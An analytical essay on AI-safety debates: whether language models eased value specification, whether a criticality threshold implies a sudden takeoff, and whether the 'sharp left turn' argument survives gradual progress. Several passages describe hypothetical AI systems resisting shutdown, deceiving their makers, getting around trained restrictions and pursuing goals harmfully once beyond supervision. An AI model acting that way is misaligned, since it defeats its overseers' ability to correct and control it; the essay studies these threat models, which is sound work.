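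Barnett divided alignment into value specification, which means writing down what people value in a form that an AI could safely pursue, and getting the AI to pursue it. Alignment researchers often call these outer and inner alignment. MIRI's writers had illustrated value specification with stories about instructions followed too literally. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be far from the middle of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

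GPT-4 usually does what people mean rather than what they literally ask, and it gives sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett thought this put it on a path to solving value specification about as well as an ordinary person could. Developers could ask a later model whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as the description of human values that MIRI had thought so difficult to write. He was not claiming that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI had expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and he warned against the second misreading at the top of the post. He thought GPT-4 was much more useful than an AI that merely understands people, because GPT-4 would answer their questions, while the other AI might lie to them or stay silent.

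Despite the warning, Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model reality accurately. Barnett protested that he had explicitly denied claiming Yudkowsky thought this, and that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had all misread him.

Soares eventually answered that the hard part of specifying values had always been finding goals that remain good when something far smarter than people pursues them as hard as it can, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labor and your car has a flat tire. People can't find such goals directly either, he thought, so an AI that matches them at answering ethical questions hasn't solved the problem. He also thought that choosing a good goal was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest was making an AI pursue any chosen goal at all.

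Barnett asked for a prediction of something people can do that language models still wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with the indirect methods that alignment researchers have since invented, such as telling an AI to work out what people would want if they thought about it for longer. But he considered this only loosely related to the ability he had in mind, so a model that passed would not have settled the argument.

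### Which reading fits the older texts?

MIRI's older writings support Yudkowsky on whether a superintelligence would understand people. Soares wrote in the abstract of his 2016 paper on value learning that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI's 2017 research agenda made the same point by comparing AI to people who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. These passages predate GPT-3, so MIRI did not invent the distinction between understanding and caring to explain away language models, and Barnett agreed with all of this.

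He was also right about the narrower claim he actually made, that MIRI had treated value specification as a serious difficulty of its own. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In the 2017 talk, he said that most of the critical work was in designing a good way for AI to learn values and in properly connecting the result to the part of the AI that pursues goals. Someone who heard that talk would not have guessed that Soares considered choosing the goal less than a fifth of the problem.

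Language models are weaker evidence about whether value specification has become easy. MIRI was asking for a description of human values that a very powerful optimizer could safely act on. In its 2017 agenda, it imagined a superintelligence that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects while trying to cure cancer. GPT-4's good judgment in ordinary conversations doesn't show what would happen if a much more powerful system searched for the outcome GPT-4 rated highest, because the system might find something that merely looked good to GPT-4.

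But the essay about the burning building isn't about strange futures. In it, Yudkowsky wrote about capturing "all the judgments you would make", which Barnett reasonably took to mean the judgments of an ordinary person. One reader thought that much of the argument came from two meanings of "human values". Barnett meant what people say they value when asked, while MIRI meant what people would value after an idealized process of reflection. Barnett considered the second an aspiration of Yudkowsky's, not a minimum standard for survival. As evidence, he quoted Yudkowsky's later statement that alignment meant only an AI that would not kill literally everyone, not one with perfect goals.

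Soares said he had often started with the fragility of human values because it was the first step for most audiences, and that he had meant to move on to indirect methods and then to more modest goals. That may well be true, but people who stopped at the first step would have expected AI assistants to fail in ways they mostly haven't.

His one direct concession about language models was that an AI trained on human text would not find humanity completely foreign, as a mathematically simple program developed with very little exposure to people might. He said he didn't recall anyone relying on that argument, and that MIRI had always assumed an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what people value.

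### Does it matter that understanding came early?

A commenter called Gallabytes went further than Barnett, telling Yudkowsky that he had "very clearly thought" that a major part of the problem was that AIs would not understand human concepts and preferences until about the time they became superintelligent. Gallabytes wrote that everyone agreed about what a superintelligence would understand, and that the dispute was about the systems that come before it. Gallabytes added that the world had turned out "much more gradual than you expected" and that the order in which abilities appeared was informative.

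Barnett found some support for this in an exchange from 2010. Another forum member had written that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and added that he would have to try to remember the line. A defender of Yudkowsky pointed out that the original writer went on to compare the gap to the few decades computers took to go from playing a legal game of chess to beating a grandmaster, so superintelligence could still arrive a few decades after AI understands English. Even so, the exchange and the admission by Yudkowsky's colleague are good evidence that MIRI expected little time between fluent language and AI far beyond human ability.

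Bensinger argued that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would master language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky would not have felt that a large part of the alignment problem was solved. Nothing in the older texts that Barnett quoted contradicts this, so Gallabytes was probably right about the timing but wrong that Yudkowsky had "very clearly" considered language a major part of the problem.

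The timing of an AI's understanding still matters for one of MIRI's arguments. In an essay on why a superintelligence would not correct its own values, Bensinger imagined programmers who write an AI's goals while it is too simple to understand what they mean. By the time it understands, it is powerful and still pursues what they wrote. If an AI understands people for years before it becomes powerful, its developers can use that understanding when they set its goals.

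Bensinger asked for a concrete way this would help. Gallabytes suggested making AI systems think out loud in text that people could read. Reasoning models later made something like this possible. Bensinger agreed that language ability opened up some new research directions, but he did not think language ability solved a major part of the problem. MIRI had explored one of these directions with a project on visible thoughts.

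Yudkowsky conceded that language models brought some good news. They might end up at the center of AI, and ordinary sentences might then play an essential part in how it thinks. He called this a small update in favor of success. But he called it a huge update in the other direction that AI had come from deep learning, which produces networks whose workings people can't readily understand.

He also doubted that developers should base a superintelligence's goals on a model's knowledge of how people talk about morality. He preferred goals such as having little impact on the world or accepting correction, which he said weren't in the training text because people don't have those values. Another commenter replied that people write about such ideas often enough for a model to learn them. That is a good answer about where an AI could get the concepts, but it doesn't explain how developers would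 make an AI act on them, which MIRI had described as a separate difficulty in its 2017 agenda.

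## Can steady progress before a threshold tell us what happens after it?

Yudkowsky's concessions did not affect his central claim, because that claim concerns what happens after AI passes the criticality threshold. If a process is steady below a threshold and runs away above it, someone who believes in the threshold should expect years of steady progress first. He has used nuclear fission as his example since 2008.

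### The first nuclear pile

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is 0.5, a hundred splits cause fifty more, then twenty-five, and the reaction dies out, but if k is above 1, each round is larger than the last.

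Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. On December 2, with the 57th layer in place, his team began pulling out the last control rod, a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. After each pull, the radiation rose and then leveled off. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the reading would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes, and he kept the pile running for 28 minutes.

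At 0.9994, the radiation would have leveled off again. Yudkowsky argued that a very small change in the pile greatly changed its behavior, and that anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. He and Soares still use the example in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that the radiation rose about 16,000-fold in those 28 minutes, and that a reactor explodes if k goes another 0.65 percent past the threshold.

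In the AI version, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky called the analogy "inexact", because nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. But he thought that if improvements triggered other improvements regularly enough, someone looking at the process as a whole could still ask what the average k was. On this view, the sequence from GPT-3 to GPT-5 could be like the first 56 layers.

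The story also contains an argument against him, because the readings below the threshold were informative. Each time the rod came out further, the radiation leveled off at a higher intensity. With a steady trickle of stray neutrons, that intensity is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so a physicist can use it to work out how close k is to 1. Fermi therefore knew in advance which pull on the rod would start the runaway reaction.

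In 2008, one reader raised a version of this objection, writing that Fermi had a powerful model that made a precise prediction, and that in the debate Hanson, not Yudkowsky, claimed to be reasoning from a well-tested theory. Another reader thought this gave Hanson too much credit, since he had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had not produced the math needed to quantify his own forecast.

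Yudkowsky and Soares now accept part of this. They write that people are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions, and that uncertainty about where a threshold lies should make everyone more worried. This uncertainty is a good reason to be careful near a threshold, but it isn't evidence of how close we are to one.

### A toy model

Simple arithmetic can illustrate how each side can use the analogy, though real improvements differ in size and take different amounts of time. Suppose engineers make one improvement, and each improvement leads to k more. The total is 1 + k + k² + k³ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. That total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

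Growth changes in kind at k = 1, as Yudkowsky says, but the amplification rises well before that. How much warning this rise gives depends on how k changes over time. In the table below, k either rises by 0.1 a year or stays at 0.2 for nine years and then jumps.

| Year | k if it climbs | Amplification | k if it jumps | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
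| 8 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.0 | no limit | 1.0 | no limit |

If k climbs steadily, people in year 9 know that something extraordinary is happening, but if it jumps, they have no idea. The two cases look exactly the same in year 2, so people can't tell from a low reading which one they are in. Several years of flat readings make a steady climb to an early threshold less likely, but they don't make a jump any less likely. Even a steady climb gives most of its warning late, because the pace of progress only doubles over the first five years, and people could easily attribute that to bigger budgets.

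The analogy also leaves out how long each round takes. For the pile to double every two minutes at a k of 1.0006, each round of splitting had to take about a tenth of a second. If a round of AI improvement took three months, because developers had to train a new model each time, doubling would take nearly 300 years at the same k and about five months at a k of 1.5. Even with k above 1, a takeoff lasting hours or weeks therefore needs either very short rounds, perhaps because the AI can rewrite itself without a long training run, or a k so large that a few rounds are enough.

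### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same problem as a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: the rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving the system, whether by its developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

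If an AI does all the work of improving itself, doubling its intelligence doubles the optimization power. If recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence then grows by a constant percentage each year. If recalcitrance also doubles each time, its intelligence grows by a fixed amount each year, and the percentage falls. The percentage rises only if recalcitrance falls, so an AI that improves itself doesn't automatically take off.

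In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes his argument as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research. Good missed the possibility that the improvements could keep getting smaller even if each AI built a better one.

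Bostrom's formula is true more or less by definition. It can't predict anything until somebody measures recalcitrance separately from the growth it is supposed to explain. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, presented this as an open research problem called "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He wanted people to formalize theories of how much extra intelligence an investment in intelligence produces, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

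### Would k jump?

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff is in effect that k will climb. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at AI research. The next doubling of research speed might take another six months, and the one after that three. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling them took a year. A new process normally overtakes an old one when it becomes equally fast.

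Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could locate that moment, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task was falling. Yudkowsky said this would be cool to measure but wasn't obviously relevant to anything important. His reply was weak because his own theory depends on a growth rate. Economists now use almost exactly Christiano's measure.

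Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what happens when AI takes over the last human tasks. If AI speeds up half of a job enormously and people do the other half at their usual pace, the whole job goes at most twice as fast. If AI takes over 90 percent, the limit is ten times, and at 99 percent it is a hundred. This is known as Amdahl's law. It implies that removing the last few human tasks could release a lot of speed at once, which supports Yudkowsky's view. Christiano replied that by then people would be making modest contributions to the output, not holding everything else up. Companies have a strong incentive to deal with the worst delay first, which supports Christiano's view as long as they can fix the delays. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. As its AI wrote more code, the time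 people needed to review it became the new limit.

Christiano described one way that k could jump. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. Nothing so extreme has happened, but the use of AI in research can change quickly. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced shows that the typical researcher there spent about $150 a day on coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, in early July 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. Willison guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that one of the things k depends on can change a great deal in two months, though it doesn't measure k itself, because spending four times as much on agents doesn't make research four times as fast.

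None of this applies to Byrnes, who expects an abrupt takeoff even without self-improvement.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a jump is the human species. In 2008 he guessed that our ancestors' ability to model one another's behavior led to better models of themselves, and then to language, politics and a contest to be cleverer than everybody else. Natural selection did not have to speed up. Each change made the next one easier to reach, or, as Yudkowsky put it, "we fell up the stairs." He said nobody could speak with authority about the order of events, and that he was working from a sample of one.

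In 2021 he pressed the point harder, arguing that the small genetic gap between chimpanzees and humans proves that small additions to a mind's design can bring many abilities at once. He also argued that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, a very short time in evolutionary terms. He concluded that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might precede AI that is great at it by about a month.

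The first argument is reasonable. Human evolution shows that such additions exist, but not that AI developers will come across one suddenly. Christiano's point that engineers select for usefulness at every stage is a reason to doubt that they will.

The argument from timing is much weaker. It applies the ratio between the speeds of cultural and genetic evolution to AI systems doing AI research. Culture was faster than genetic evolution because it worked in a new way, with living people copying ideas from one another instead of waiting for their descendants to inherit better genes. AI systems would mostly do what human researchers already do, such as writing code and running experiments, only faster, so there is no obvious reason for the ratio to apply. It might apply if an AI could edit its own mind directly, which people can't do, but then the argument would depend on that ability, and the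 timing of human history would add nothing.

Yudkowsky himself has warned against reading numbers straight off the fossil record. Yudkowsky, in *New report*, his 2013 announcement of the paper on returns, argued that the growth of our ancestors' brains shows that extra brain was becoming more valuable for survival, presumably because the wiring had improved. He said it was not direct evidence of how much intelligence a bigger brain buys. So the precedent can't supply a value for k, either before or after the jump. (He and Soares also use human evolution in an argument about alignment, which doesn't depend on speed.)

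### Measuring the feedback

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky remarked that economists rarely measure how many discoveries it takes to produce a new one. Readers told him that the literature on endogenous growth tries to do this, and he added a note acknowledging it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group of nine made up mostly of academic economists and staff at the AI testing organization METR, applied an endogenous growth model to AI. They asked whether progress would speed up by itself if companies stopped adding researchers and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

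They start with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The strength of this feedback loop is the product of three factors.

- The return to research is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, compared with how fast research effort grows. Both seem to have been roughly tripling every year, so they set this factor at 1.
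- The second factor is how much capability improves when algorithms do. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, and estimate a gain of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency.
- The third factor is how much research effort increases for each extra point of capability. They found almost no direct evidence for this one.

If the product is below 1, the growth rate falls over time unless companies keep adding resources. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate holds steady, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates. The first two factors multiply to 6.5, so for the product to reach 1, the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent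 more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so the loop was too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure even lower.

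This product works much like k in the toy model. If the three factors stay constant and companies keep adding resources at a steady rate, progress settles at 1/(1 − k) times the pace it would have without AI's help. The fourfold figure gives a k of nearly 0.6 and a pace a little over twice as fast. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give a k between about 0.14 and 0.28 and an acceleration of about 16 to 39 percent. By any of these estimates, AI research is still well short of the threshold.

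But the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point has been growing. If the effect rose steadily from zero, the latest point would be worth about 18 percent, which is above the threshold. The same calculation based on a twofold gain puts the latest point at about 9 percent. These estimates are too crude to show where AI research stands, but they show that the choice of survey can determine whether the result is above the threshold. Two of the researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and meant as a first draft, and that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

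A company might try a more direct test by checking whether AI has doubled its overall pace of progress for a sustained period. In the toy model, a doubling corresponds to a k of 0.5, so a company that found no doubling would conclude that k was lower. This would be weak evidence. The formula counts all the later improvements that an improvement leads to, and a company that adopted a better model last month won't have seen most of them yet. The size of the speed-up is also an estimate, because nobody can observe the same company over the same period without AI. Finally, a result of "less than double" fits a k of 0.05 as well as 0.45, and it doesn't show whether k is about to jump.

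In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a better test as a thought experiment. A critic had said that computer chips were already improving themselves, because engineers use computers to design them. Yudkowsky asked how much the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed computers from 2018. An AI company could run the first half of that experiment today by giving some of its teams last year's models. Cunningham and colleagues ask for something similar, a randomized trial of how extra capability affects researchers' productivity, which only the companies could run on their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside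 the companies.

### Would an acceleration last?

Even if k rises above 1, it might not stay there. At the start of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson described "storms" in which tools rapidly improve one another. He said that these usually run out quickly, with no more than three large and lasting exceptions in human history.

Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar, which they call growth spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step almost free cuts the total cost nearly in half, but the cost can barely fall further until AI learns to improve the first step.

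They cite a METR experiment from July 2026 that found such a pattern on a small scale. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. AI agents found their first speed-ups cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly as spending rose. One task on a small model can't settle what happens in a large company, but Yudkowsky's 2013 paper called for this kind of evidence, and this result goes against a runaway.

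Computing power is another possible limit. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for the final training of its models. If testing new ideas takes large experiments, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips may not get much further than a thousand would. One attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing chips was inconclusive. There is also evidence that many past algorithmic improvements worked best in very large training runs, so further improvements might not help much unless companies kept building bigger data centers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found that kind of improvement because companies were expanding so fast. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers or an AI might look for a different kind.

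Yudkowsky and Soares answer all such arguments about limits in the same way. A bullet's speed has a limit too, they write, and the bullet still goes through skin. They are right that having a limit doesn't make a process safe, but it matters where the limit is, and their argument doesn't help find it.

Other economists think the limits may not hold growth back. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, added a second feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not change this result if automation advanced fast enough. Infinite growth is impossible, so the simulation should be read as a sign of very fast growth, not as a forecast. Six years is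 still much longer than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008.

A runaway might also stay confined to certain skills. AI could become extremely good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, and improve much more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop can then pass its threshold without a matching acceleration in economic output. In that case, Christiano's test, a four-year doubling of the world economy, would not reveal that AI research had started to run away. Researchers inside the companies would be best placed to notice, if they were measuring the right thing.

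## Has gradual progress weakened the sharp left turn argument?

Nate Soares introduced the sharp left turn in a June 2022 post called *A central AI alignment problem*. He expected an AI's abilities to generalize to situations unlike those in its training, but not its good behavior. This prediction about alignment doesn't depend on a criticality threshold. Soares also said he was not talking about recursive self-improvement. An AI might take the turn that way, but people left every other animal far behind without being able to rewrite their own brains.

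### Soares's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Very different kinds of training teach an AI the same general lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and make plans that work. The lessons are the same because the logic behind them is, much as one set of arithmetic rules works for apples and for money.
2. An AI that has learned enough of these lessons tends to pick up the rest. Soares compares this to sliding into a well.
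3. An AI in the well could be pursuing almost any goal. Nothing pulls its goals toward the ones its makers intended as strongly as the well pulls on its abilities.
4. At some point an AI starts to do well so far outside its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, without having practiced its most dangerous feats.
5. Staying switched on is useful for nearly any goal. Habits that its makers trained into it, such as accepting shutdown, get in the way, and the AI finds its way around them.

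His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that passed on more of their genes, which biologists measure as inclusive genetic fitness. The apes knew nothing about genes, but they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment that was enough to spread their genes. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

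Soares also imagined a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games. It teaches them to follow goals stated in plain English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff decide that alignment was easy after all. Then one system goes through the sharp left turn and begins to resist shutdown and to deceive people when that helps.

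Soares therefore predicted that, before the turn, AI systems would keep improving on various measures of alignment and that this would give people a false sense of security. ChatGPT, released that November, was polite and helpful, as he had told people to expect. People who thought alignment was easy expected the same thing, so it isn't evidence for or against his view.

### Does the turn have to be sudden?

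Soares expected alignment to fail "in the same stroke" as abilities leapt forward, in a system that could threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He didn't say how many days or months the leap would take. Some people had told him, in an argument close to Christiano's, that a larger organization, such as a government, would already have a slightly worse AI that could stop any single system from running away. Soares answered that the one real example contradicted this, because humans sharply outperformed other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo they could carry.

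In August 2022, Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues at DeepMind took the argument apart. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided it into three claims:

- An AI's abilities will generalize to many fields it was not trained for.
- Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
- People won't be able to step in, either because it happens too fast or because they notice it and can't find a fix in time.

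"Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model" lists two further claims as optional: that abilities in different fields all generalize at the same time, and that the change is abrupt. Either would make the danger worse, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

Years of fairly even gains are some evidence against an abrupt change, but much weaker evidence about whether alignment techniques will keep working. An AI's test scores could climb smoothly for a decade, and at some point it could still become able to plan around its makers' restrictions. Smooth progress would help mainly by giving people more time to notice.

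Krakovna and colleagues also described how an abrupt change could follow years of steady progress. An AI might be improving at many skills while lacking one that the others depend on, and their example is an understanding of its own situation, including how people train and use it. Once the AI gained that understanding, it could use its other knowledge far more effectively, and people would have had little warning from its earlier scores on the separate skills.

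One of the four researchers later said that alignment could go badly wrong even if the full argument did not hold. This could happen if abilities generalized far, people failed to intervene, and alignment techniques fell short in some way. They thought most such failures would have some cause other than the techniques being fundamentally unsuited to more powerful systems. That makes the sharp left turn a special case of a broader worry, and evidence against it does little to remove that worry.

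### Is evolution a good model of AI training?

Quintin Pope accepts that human abilities rose very suddenly by evolutionary standards, but he attributes the rise to culture rather than to a sudden core of intelligence.

Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die because only their genes pass to the next generation. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimated that a brain adjusting itself twice a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time natural selection takes to make one. Humans keep some of that learning by teaching it to their children. Even if only one part in ten thousand survives, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

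AI developers put most of their computing power into training one big network, whereas evolution in effect trained millions of small ones and deleted them, so developers never had that kind of waste to eliminate. Pope cited OpenAI's report that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth or even a ten-thousandth of the computing power. He compared learning from evolution to taking safety advice from a car company whose cars explode because it uses land mines as hubcaps. To repeat what happened to humans, he wrote, a developer would have to build one learning system inside another, give the inner one about a billion times more optimization power, and leave it unsupervised.

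Pope also objected to the condom example, in which Soares treats modern people as a system that behaved well in training and then badly in a new environment. Pope argued that each person learns afresh from birth, so modern people are more like new training runs of the same design on different data. They therefore aren't a good illustration of an AI that changes after its makers release it.

Pope's account is a good reply to anyone who thinks humans became powerful only through a small change in the brain. It is less effective against Soares, who gave a similar account in a follow-up post. He wrote that a huge number of modern human abilities are in culture and textbooks rather than genes. He expected AI to make many of its gains in a similar way, outside gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's numbers during training. As Soares understood him, one researcher had argued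 that each training step could push a system toward both greater ability and better goals. Soares replied that this assumed all the gains came from training.

The two agree on a good deal about humans but disagree about whether AI could learn on a comparable scale outside training. LLMs already learn a little this way. In 2020, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, but it kept nothing once the conversation was over. In that respect, an LLM is more like the animals in Pope's account than like people. Developers can let a model save notes for later, which is a simple form of culture. But Pope's point about scale still applies. He didn't think AI research had an untapped resource a billion times larger than what it was already using, so a model that remembered everything could improve a great deal without repeating humanity's leap.

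He did think a fast takeoff was possible by other routes. AI systems might come to contribute more to AI research than people do, or might collect their own training data. He considered the data route riskier, because a model's values come much more from its data than from its design. He expected both to be less abrupt than the human case, and thought researchers could study them in advance on existing systems.

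### What Byrnes keeps

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out most of what makes it work. Scientific progress requires people to come up with ideas, share them, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those without limit. LLMs can absorb and transmit ideas as people do, but Byrnes thought that no public model in early 2025 could select good ideas and build on them to any significant degree. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and textbook writers can leave it out of the next edition, but a model's correction lasted only until the end of the conversation unless its developers trained it again.

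Byrnes's example of the full process is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information. DeepMind's AlphaZero also improved by playing chess against itself, but it had a built-in simulator that recognized checkmate. Formal proof checkers can do the same job in mathematics. No such checker exists for military strategy, law or running a business, so an AI that keeps learning in those fields needs good judgment about which ideas fit together.

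In his story, a demigod called Ev takes the place of evolution. She designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to spread their genes. She gave them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as hunger and a fear of pain. She tested the design in Africa, where it worked well, and then left. When she returns in 2025, people have the same brains and drives, but they eat ice cream, explore video game worlds without leaving the house, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

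Ev stands for AI developers, who will also design a learning system and test it in conditions they know. Byrnes keeps the part of the evolution analogy in which humans changed their own circumstances. The humans Ev designed invented things she had never considered, then had to decide whether they wanted those things. He argues that a system that keeps learning by itself will put its designers in Ev's position, because its discoveries will lead it into situations where nobody has tested it. Byrnes therefore ties the danger to unsupervised, open-ended learning, and he considers an AI that only answers questions while people check its work much safer.

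The AI writers Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that Ev ought to be fairly pleased, because humans haven't gone extinct and most people still want children. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional, so readers can give her whatever goals they like, and that his argument only requires her to be surprised. That claim is much weaker than Soares's, because developers might be surprised by an AI and still like what it did. The story does not show that a disaster is likely.

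AI companies can also watch their creations, whereas Ev didn't check on hers for 100,000 years. Byrnes considers this a bigger advantage than testing a system before release, which he doubts can ever give high confidence. But he worries that people won't be able to follow a system that keeps developing ideas of its own.

### Does alignment generalize further?

Some optimists reverse Soares's claim, arguing that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Beren Millidge argued this in 2024, and Pope has made similar arguments. As Byrnes summarizes their view, people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is against making one. On this view, an AI that learns people's preferences can apply them to things that nobody is able to do yet, and it can ask when it is unsure.

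LLMs have made this argument more plausible, because they usually understand what people mean. A commenter on Byrnes's review pointed out that Ev could give people only a few crude drives, while an LLM learns from millions of personal stories, court judgments and books of philosophy. Another commenter thought that goals expressed as concepts carry over to new situations much better than something like a taste for sugar, so developers should try to give AI such goals.

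The usual reply is that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. MIRI's writers gave Barnett the same reply. *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* argues that an AI that really held the right goal would keep it through the turn, but that training might shape only the AI's behavior, just as parents can force a child to behave without changing what the child values.

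Defenders of Soares's view also argue that factual mistakes tend to get corrected, while mistakes in goals don't. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. When it uses the rule to design a bridge, its calculations will contradict each other, and a clever model will track down the error. If it has instead learned to make people dependent on it when its makers wanted it to be kind, no failed calculation will expose the mistake. The model might dislike this trait and try to change it, but that depends on the values it already has.

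This difference is real, and it matters most when people stop supervising the system, because during training they can supply the missing correction themselves. Byrnes reconciles the two sides in a similar way, saying that the optimists describe how people use LLMs now, with a person involved at nearly every step, while the pessimists describe a system that learns far beyond what its makers understand. He considered whether an AI with good motives would keep them while learning by itself, and concluded that this was "neither fine-by-default nor doomed", though he still leaned toward pessimism overall.

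### Why "not yet" doesn't settle it

In a comment on Byrnes's review, a reader argued that steady improvement was a reason for hope. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for the first stage of training grows as the twentieth power of the desired accuracy. Doubling the accuracy would therefore take about a million times as much computing power. Each new model would then be only a little better than the last, and developers could fix whatever went wrong before building the next one.

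Byrnes rephrased this, uncharitably by his own account, as the claim that no sharp left turn has happened and so none ever will. The reader said he had meant only that any turn would probably be slow. Byrnes answered that LLMs had improved because people kept giving them more layers, new data and new training methods, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains and no outside help. He saw the turn as the change from systems that can't improve without outside help to systems that can. He thought this change had not started, so the behavior of existing LLMs couldn't show whether it would go well.

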